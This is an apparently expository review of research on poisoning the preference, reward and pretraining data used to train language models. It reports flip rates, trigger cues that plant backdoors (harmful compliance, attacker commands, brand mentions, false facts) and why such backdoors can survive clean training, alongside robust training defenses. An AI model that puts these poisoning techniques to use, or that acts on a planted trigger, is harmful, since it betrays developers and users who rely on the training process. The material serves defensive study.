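Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to make a reward model favor or disfavor particular outcomes. On safety comparisons for LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a success rate of nearly 100%, and the damage carried over to policies trained on that reward model. In many of their other tests, including simulated robots, Atari games and recommendations, similar success required flipping labels on 1% to 10% of the data. They also tried several existing defenses against data poisoning, but none worked consistently, and the attack stayed almost fully effective in the safety task.

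A larger comparison, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), used DPO to train 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that the results varied widely. In one test, the researchers corrupted 3% of a public dataset so that the models would mention a chosen brand or political subject when a cue was present. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Within Llama-2-7B alone, mentions rose by 96 points for one target and by 4 for another.

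Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's size alone does not protect it from poisoning. They also found that the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the share of corrupted comparisons, with no sudden jump at a threshold.

Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt 3–4% of the comparisons to plant a general backdoor for harmful behavior through a reward model and PPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar effect with 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons, in three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

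Most of that reduction in corrupted data came from choosing which comparisons to corrupt. GPT-4 rated how harmful the corrupted Llama 2 model's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the rating was 3.42 with a selected 0.5% of comparisons corrupted, 3.43 with a random 4% corrupted, and 2.26 with a random 0.5% corrupted. But a second measure, based on a clean reward model, showed more harm from the random 4% than from the selected 0.5%.

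The selection relied on a model already trained on the clean data, and the most influential comparisons differed between models. Llama 2's set had almost no overlap with the other two models' sets, so an attacker without access to the model would have trouble repeating the result. A lower β made the models more vulnerable, as the theory predicts when clean labels contradict the target. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested filters that flag examples with unusual internal representations or gradients, but these did not separate the corrupted comparisons from the rest.

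A model can learn corrupted preferences without often acting on them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train a Pythia model and a Qwen model on a dataset in which 10% of the comparisons had been made to favor the attacker's responses. After training, both models preferred those responses in about 99% of the corrupted pairs. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. DPO rewards a change in the relative odds of two responses, so a model can prefer the attacker's response in nearly every training pair while that response remains too improbable for the model to write it often.

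### Votes from ordinary users

A model can prefer a response that it would not write, which also limits the results of Hilel and colleagues on user feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings and tried to make the model accept invented facts. They measured success by checking which of two statements the model gave a higher probability. An attacker who could write the rated responses succeeded on 97% of questions. One who could only write prompts and vote succeeded on 65%, compared with 5% before training.

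A further experiment tested false financial news with different amounts of ordinary feedback, running the training 240 times for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 malicious ones raised the model's preference for the false statement from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the preference rose from 32% to 73%. Five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the increase from 58 percentage points to 41, a much smaller reduction than if the effect depended only on the proportion of malicious ratings. However, the ordinary ratings came from a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, and they were unrelated to the false news.

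In a 2026 version presented at an ICLR workshop, Hilel and colleagues report that the effect persists under DPO as well as KTO and leaves general abilities intact. Their poster also reports how often the models repeated the false claims in free answers. For the invented facts, the success rate was 65% on multiple-choice questions and 11% in free answers. For the financial news, the rates were 87% and 8%. The multiple-choice results show that votes can change what a model treats as likely, but they greatly overstate how often users would encounter the false claims.

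### Corruption in successive training stages

An attack that works at one stage of training may disappear at the next. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests containing a cue, and tracked them through instruction tuning and then DPO or PPO in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Corrupting 2% of the examples that teach refusal, or about 90, initially made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the cue. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced this rate to nearly zero.

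A small amount of later corruption could revive the backdoor, so it had been suppressed rather than erased. The table shows final success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO.

| Refusal examples corrupted | Comparisons corrupted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack in the last row as a better way to use a total corruption rate of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to different datasets, and the refusal set is only about a tenth the size of the preference dataset. The combined attack therefore used fewer corrupted items, in addition to spreading them over two stages.

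PPO was harder to corrupt. Flipping 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. When instruction tuning was also corrupted, the attack largely succeeded in the larger models, but the smallest remained resistant. This is probably because rewarding harmful answers has little effect if PPO never samples any, and a backdoor from instruction tuning can make the model produce them. A clean DPO stage between instruction tuning and PPO removed the advantage of corrupting both.

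Sanderson and colleagues remark that GRPO with rule-based rewards, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, is essentially robust to corrupted preference data because it uses no preference labels. However, the training prompts can still be malicious.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 corrupted prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems, without changing the program that checked the answers. These prompts tied the reward for a correct answer to compliance with a harmful request. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the rate of harmful responses to prompts with the cue rose from 14% to 67%. Training on the corrupted prompts alone produced almost the same rate, so the 8,000 clean problems provided no visible protection. Rule-based rewards can't replace preference data for qualities such as tone, which no program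 can reliably check.

### A nearly constant number of documents

The October 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the best-known evidence that an attacker need not add more poisoned samples as the dataset grows. Its main experiments target pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text, and plant a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest received about 10 or 40. At every size, 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

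This result doesn't show that 250 false comparisons can corrupt RLHF. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training, and further pretraining on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor that switched the model's language.

Later work shows that some backdoors from pretraining survive subsequent training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to operate a computer through text commands. They corrupted 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a cue would make the model run an attacker's command, then used only clean data for instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With a cue that can occur naturally, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, which implies an average success rate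 of at least 8% per attempt. With a cue that the attacker has to insert, the figure for 32 attempts was 10.5%.

All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was about 100 million corrupted tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents above. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Both Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues used clean safety comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. These comparisons suppressed the backdoor for harmful answers but hardly affected the one for computer commands. This may be because they directly discourage harmful answers and contain little or nothing about running commands, but the experiments also differ in several other ways, including the amount and timing of the corruption.

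### Why more clean data may not help

In theory, when clean data contradict the attacker's target, the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows with the amount of clean data. In the experiments, more clean data often make little difference. These results could both hold because clean data counteract a change they contradict but provide no evidence about a rare input they never contain. This explanation is an inference from the theory and the experiments, and none of the studies tests it directly.

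In the earlier example with responses A and C, C wins 10% of clean comparisons, and the attacker wants to raise C's probability from 1% to 90% at β = 0.1. This requires a reward gap of 0.739, which corresponds to C winning 68% of comparisons. Suppose the reward model has two weights. One sets the gap between C and A on every prompt, and the other is added only when the prompt contains the cue.

If no clean comparison contains the cue, the clean data hold the general gap near −2.2. The extra weight must then be about 2.9 to reach the target on prompts with the cue. Let n be the number of corrupted comparisons, all of which contain the cue and favor C. At the target, each pulls the extra weight upward with a strength of 1 − 0.677 = 0.323. With a weight penalty of λ = 1, the balance is

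2.9 = 0.323n,

which gives n of about 9. The number of clean comparisons does not appear in this equation. The next table compares it with the number of ordinary comparisons needed to change the answer on every prompt.

| Clean comparisons | Needed to change every prompt | Needed to change only prompts with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,800 | about 9 |
| 10,000 | about 18,000 | about 9 |
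| 100,000 | about 180,000 | about 9 |

A few honest comparisons containing the cue would restore the resistance. Each honest comparison that follows the same 10% pattern raises the number of examples the attacker needs by about 1.8, so 1,000 of them would raise it from 9 to about 1,800. The figure of 9 is specific to this toy model with λ = 1. A real network may need many more examples to recognize the cue.

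The near-constant counts in the fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* fit this account, although those experiments used example answers instead of comparisons. The researchers added ordinary instructions but always kept the number of clean refusals of harmful requests equal to the number of corrupted examples, so the added data had little bearing on the planted behavior. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that attacks without a cue, which must change the model's answers to ordinary prompts, were much harder. Even when the attacker selected which comparisons to corrupt, corrupting 25% of the data had only about the same effect as corrupting 50% at random.

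Broad damage to a model should also depend on the share of bad data, because clean text covers the inputs on which quality falls. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grew approximately as a power of the share of corrupted text.

The two-weight model also suggests how clean training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. Later comparisons without the cue can further lower the general preference for C until C becomes rare even with the cue. The extra weight remains, so a little more corruption can bring C back.

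Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but their prompts shared a cue. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar but clean lists, which the model had written without the German instructions or the cue, the trained model answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that contained the cue. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instruction data removed the effect.

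Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression in which the planted behavior could come from either the task or the cue. The share of the behavior that carries over to new prompts with the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of corrupted and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task or to the cue. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 corrupted examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, because they show that the task alone does not produce the behavior. Unrelated examples leave it at 3%.

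These experiments did not use preference comparisons. When corrupted examples became so rare that the average training batch contained less than one, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. A constant number of corrupted examples is therefore unlikely to be enough at every scale.

### What would test this explanation

A direct test would fix the number of corrupted comparisons and separately increase three kinds of clean ones: unrelated comparisons, comparisons on the same subject without the cue, and honestly labeled comparisons that contain the cue. If the explanation is right, the number of corrupted comparisons needed to implant the backdoor should grow in proportion to the clean data only when the third kind is added. The second kind could suppress the backdoor or sharpen it. The experiment would need to cover both DPO and PPO and measure the text the models generate freely.

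Most of the preference experiments can't show whether an attack depends on the number or the share of corrupted comparisons, because they vary the share within a single dataset. In the DPO study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, 4% of the dataset was about 1,700 comparisons, but the results don't show whether a dataset ten times as large would require 1,700 or 17,000. The tests with user ratings varied the numbers of both corrupted and ordinary ratings, but only up to 10,000 ordinary ones.

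Extrapolating to the largest commercial models is even harder, because the preference experiments described here stop at 14 billion parameters and the pretraining experiments at 13 billion. The effect of size is also inconsistent. Attack success rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models trained on mathematics, it fell from 74% at 3 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion.

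Developers of frontier models may also filter their data more heavily, combine more training stages, and collect new comparisons from each version of a model. A larger dataset is more likely to include honestly labeled comparisons that contain a naturally occurring cue, but it may still have none that contain a cue an attacker invented. It is not known how many false comparisons these developers' training data could include before an attack succeeded.

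## Training methods that tolerate corrupted comparisons

A developer who expects some comparisons to be false can choose a training method that limits the damage. If labels flip at random at a known rate, the developer can predict the average effect of the flips and subtract it. Knowing the rate isn't enough when an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt, and even the best methods can then only limit the damage.

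### Correcting random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted DPO to labels that each flip independently with a known probability ε below one half. Their method replaces the loss ℓ on each comparison with

[(1 − ε) ℓ(observed label) − ε ℓ(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

The formula's average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. Let a be the loss on the true label and b the loss on its reverse. The formula gives [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε) if the label is intact, which has probability 1 − ε, and [(1 − ε)b − εa]/(1 − 2ε) if it has flipped, which has probability ε. In the average, the terms in b cancel, leaving a.

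For example, if a response is better by 2 points and wins 88.1% of comparisons, randomly flipping 10% of the labels cuts its win rate to 80.5%. Robust DPO in effect subtracts 10 percentage points and divides by 0.8, which restores 88.1%. Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds a share of the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which shrinks the fitted gap in this example to about 1.1 points, below the true gap of 2.

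The correction also magnifies sampling noise. For log-linear policies and data that cover every feature direction, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Robust DPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 comparisons between movie reviews, then trained GPT-2-large to write positive reviews. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. Applying the same correction to the reward model raised PPO's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing the assumed rate, ε, by cross-validation.

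### Why the correction backfires against an attacker

When the policy is log-linear, flipping a preference label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount. Robust DPO makes this shift 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as in standard DPO, because its correction gives extra weight to every observed label, including the false ones.

In the earlier attack on 1,000 comparisons of C with A, 577 flips raise C's share from 10% to 67.7%. If the dataset also has 9,000 correctly labeled comparisons on other prompts, 5.77% of all labels are false. Even if the developer knows this rate and applies robust DPO with it, the correction raises C's share further, to 70.0%. If the flips had fallen at random across the dataset, C's share would have been about 14.6%, and the correction would have brought it back to 10%.

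The order of random and deliberate label flips also matters. Some systems protect annotators' privacy by randomly flipping labels before anyone else sees them, a form of local differential privacy. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove that corruption after this step is harder to handle than corruption before it, for both RLHF and DPO with linear models. The correction for the random flips may explain why. If the privacy step flips 25% of labels, it halves any earlier shift in the win rate, and the correction then restores the shift to its original size by doubling it. A shift of 10 percentage points introduced after the privacy step is not halved, so the correction doubles it to 20.

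### Tolerating any corruption of a fixed fraction

In the Huber contamination model, most of the data are uncorrupted, but a fraction ε may be arbitrary. Mandal and colleagues apply a strong version of this model to preference data. An attacker inspects all N comparisons and then changes the responses or labels in up to εN of them in any way. The learner knows ε but not which comparisons were changed.

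Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model by trimmed likelihood, which keeps only the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the reward model explains best.
2. Form a set of reward models that fit the data almost as well.
3. Use an existing corruption-robust method for offline reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well even under the least favorable reward in the set.

Finding the best subset exactly is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward model and choosing which comparisons to keep until the fit barely improves. Mandal and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds for this approximate solution. Because the attacker may also have altered the responses, the algorithm filters out suspicious feature differences before it starts.

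Trimming by likelihood can fail when false labels form a local majority. In the example with 577 flips, the honest labels that prefer A are now the unlikely ones, so the algorithm may discard them. The theorem excludes this case by requiring uniform coverage, meaning that the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction. When feature vectors have length at most 1, the variation in the least-covered direction must be at least 5ε.

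This condition is strict for a language model. The smallest number of features in any model that Kusaka and colleagues tested was 3,072. For that model, the variation in the least-covered direction is at most 4/3,072, so the theorem applies only if at most 0.026% of comparisons are corrupt.

Under uniform coverage, the loss in true reward is nearly proportional to ε, the fraction of comparisons that are corrupt. Weaker conditions, which require the data to cover only the policy the learner is compared with, give weaker bounds. The table shows how much each bound improves when ε falls from 1% to 0.1% and everything else stays fixed.

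| Coverage condition | Loss grows roughly as | Improvement from tenfold less corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε, times a slowly growing factor | 6.2 times |
| Generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 3.2 times |
| Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 1.8 times |

The fourth root comes from the third step, where the learner searches for the least favorable reward. This search depends on how the value of the best policy changes with the reward. The existing robust method returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the learner has to estimate the change by perturbing the reward and running the method again. Mandal and colleagues improve the rate to √ε by designing a robust method that returns this information directly, but the new method requires a different coverage condition, which is neither stronger nor weaker than the original.

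The amount of data required is another obstacle. For the fourth-root result, the number of comparisons needed grows as d⁵/ε³, where d is the number of features. If constants are ignored, 3,072 features and 1% corruption would require more than 10²³ comparisons. The paper tests its methods only in a simulated grid world and leaves language models to future work.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* why no method can remove the loss completely. Their proof is for numerical rewards, but the argument also works for comparisons.

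Suppose a prompt has one standard response and 100 alternatives, and the dataset compares each alternative with the standard response equally often. An attacker who can corrupt 0.1% of all labels can corrupt 10% of the labels for a single alternative. If that alternative then wins exactly half of its comparisons, the same data could have arisen in two ways. Honest annotators may have preferred it 60% of the time, with the attacker flipping labels against it, or 40% of the time, with the attacker flipping labels in its favor.

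Under the Bradley–Terry model, the alternative is therefore either 0.41 points better or 0.41 points worse than the standard response. Whatever the learner does, it loses at least 0.2 points in one of the two cases. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the number the attacker can corrupt grows in proportion.

For linear models with d features, Zhang and colleagues prove that corrupting a fraction ε of the comparisons leads to a worst-case loss at least of order dHε, where H is the number of decisions the agent makes in sequence. This bound is as large as the whole range of rewards once ε reaches 1/d, which is 0.033% for 3,072 features. It describes the worst possible environment, so it doesn't imply that corrupting 0.033% of a real dataset would ruin a language model.

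They also prove that if the data don't cover every direction, no learner can adapt to an unknown ε. A learner that overestimates ε has to discard some true evidence, and one that underestimates it will rely on false evidence.

### Several agents and rare bad outcomes

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to several agents that affect one another, such as autonomous vehicles. Each comparison has one label per agent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

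Under uniform coverage, the bound on the agents' total possible gain from deviating is nearly proportional to ε. If the data cover only the equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time, the bound grows as √ε. It is not known whether the √ε rate is unavoidable. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents. Since finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, again with a rate of √ε.

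All these results assume linear rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) covers more general models, but it defines corruption in terms of numerical rewards. Nika and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't apply to data that contain only preferences.

A policy with a high average reward can still fail badly in rare cases. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an online learner that maximizes conditional value-at-risk, its average reward in the worst fraction α of cases. In each of K episodes, the learner compares its trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker can flip up to C of the resulting labels after seeing them.

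The learner gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its reward estimate is uncertain, because a false label there would do the most damage. It fixes each weight before the label arrives. When the environment's behavior is known, the total shortfall over all K episodes is at most of order

(d/s)√(K/α) + dC/(sα),

where s is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of rewards. If α = 0.05, the first term, which comes from ordinary sampling noise, is 4.5 times as large as for average reward. The second term, which comes from corruption, is 20 times as large, because errors on the worst 5% of trajectories can count 20 times as much. If C stays fixed, the cost of corruption per episode shrinks as training continues. If C is a fixed share of K, it does not. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced the shortfall.

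### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues designed two defenses specifically for DPO with a log-linear policy. Both rank comparisons by impact score, which is how much the gradient would change if the comparison's label were flipped. The developer must supply K, an upper bound on the number of flipped labels.

Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K reduce the influence of the highest-scoring comparisons without trying to identify false labels. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise, where τ controls how steeply the weights change with rank. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring comparison to almost 1 at rank K.

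The analysis compares the gradient of the defended training loss with that of DPO on the full clean dataset. The difference has two parts. The first is the bias that the defense would cause even if all labels were honest. The second is the effect of false labels that survive the defense. For Trim-K, this second part is at most

K s₍K+1₎/(N − K),

where N is the number of comparisons and s₍K+1₎ is the highest score left after trimming.

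The stability theorem turns this into a bound on the policy. If Δ is the largest total gradient difference and m is the minimum curvature of the defended loss, the parameters stay within Δ/m of those from clean DPO, however long training lasts. For every prompt, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of this distance. The theorem assumes that both runs start at the same point, use all the data at every step, take small enough steps, and stay within a distance R of the reference policy's parameters.

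The curvature m can be tiny, so Yang and colleagues also consider adding a weight penalty λ, which changes the bound to (Δ + λR)/(m + λ). With Δ = 0.1, m = 0.001 and R = 30, a penalty of 0.001 lowers the bound from 100 to 65. The penalty makes training more stable, but it also pulls the policy away from the clean solution.

### When the guarantee beats doing nothing

Without any defense, K flips can move the average gradient by at most S/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. The paper's closed-form bound for Trim-K is

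(S + K s₍K+1₎)/N + K s₍K+1₎/(N − K).

This is never smaller than S/N. The closed-form bound for Soft-Trim-K is never smaller than S/N either, because any score the weights remove from the attack term reappears in the bias term. The closed-form bounds therefore can't show that either defense brings the gradient closer to the clean DPO gradient.

The defense can still help if its actual bias is smaller than the worst case assumed in the closed-form bound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons score 1, the others score 0.1, and K = 100. The undefended bound is 0.1. Trim-K reduces the surviving corruption to at most 0.011, but its closed-form bound is 0.121 because the bias could be as large as 0.11. Its guarantee is better than the undefended bound only if the actual bias is below 0.089. The bias is likely to be that small if the removed comparisons support roughly the same policy as the remaining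 ones, but a developer can't check whether they do without clean labels.

The benefit of trimming also depends on which comparisons the attacker flips. If they are mostly low-scoring ones, trimming removes honest data and leaves the false labels in place.

### What trimming achieved in experiments

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 384 fixed features and β = 1. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They chose the flips at random, by highest score, or with a greedy attack that steers DPO toward a target policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, measured on lists of 100 possible responses, so lower values are better.

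| Method | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with weight penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with weight penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with weight penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the false labels and did worse than DPO. The weight penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. Robust DPO was by far the best method for random flips but the worst in the table for both attacks. At a flip rate of 30%, its correction makes every flip 2.5 times as strong.

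Another existing method, which gives less weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly, reached 1.066 under the targeted attack. Once a policy has learned the false labels, it poorly fits the uncorrupted comparisons that contradict them, so the method gives those comparisons less weight.

Experiments on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets show that the size of the attack also matters. The next table gives the divergence under targeted flips. This divergence is measured on pairs of responses, so the numbers are not comparable with those above.

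| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with weight penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
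| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of comparisons corrupted, the penalized defense moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did. With 30% corrupted, the defense helped on all three datasets, but almost all the benefit came from the weight penalty.

Choosing K is also difficult. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues selected the K that brought the policy closest to the clean policy on held-out data. A real developer could not do this, because they would have no clean policy to compare with. For the two defenses without a weight penalty, the selected K was zero (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs.

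The only test on a neural network used a policy with eight hidden units on top of fixed features. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for DPO with a weight penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the 0.115 to 0.106. The guarantees don't extend to such a network, because the effect of flipping a label changes during training.

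### Choosing between the methods

A developer must choose a method based on the kind of corruption they expect, and a wrong guess can make the results worse. If labels are clean but the developer sets ε to 10% in robust DPO, a response that wins 80% of comparisons is treated as if it won 87.5%. If the developer sets K to 30% of the data, the divergence on clean data is 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

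| Method | Corruption assumed | What the developer must know | Guarantee | Cost on clean data | Evidence on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Independent random flips | Flip rate ε | Error bound grows by 1/(1 − 2ε) | Exaggerated preferences if ε is above zero | Language models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| Trimmed likelihood and robust reinforcement learning (Mandal and colleagues) | Any change to a fraction ε of comparisons | ε and the features | Loss between about ε and ε^(1/4), depending on coverage | Discards a fraction ε of the comparisons used to fit the reward | None |
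| Uncertainty weighting (Ni and Lai) | Up to C flips during online training | C and the features | Total shortfall grows in proportion to C | Less weight on uncertain comparisons if C is above zero | None |
| Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | Up to K flips | K and the features | Parameters stay within Δ/m of clean DPO | Discards K comparisons | A network with eight hidden units |
| Soft-Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | Up to K flips | K and the features | Same form, with different Δ and m | Less weight on K comparisons | A network with eight hidden units |

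Backdoors are difficult for all these methods. The guarantees for robust DPO and trimmed likelihood apply to reward averaged over prompts. A policy that misbehaves on one prompt in a million loses almost no average reward, so it can satisfy such a guarantee and still contain a backdoor.

The Trim-K bound holds for every prompt, but it is too loose to rule out a backdoor. After the targeted attack on 160,000 comparisons, the parameters were a distance of 32.3 from those of clean DPO. Even with this measured distance in place of Δ/m, the bound allows a KL divergence of about 520 nats on any prompt, while the average measured divergence was 0.335.
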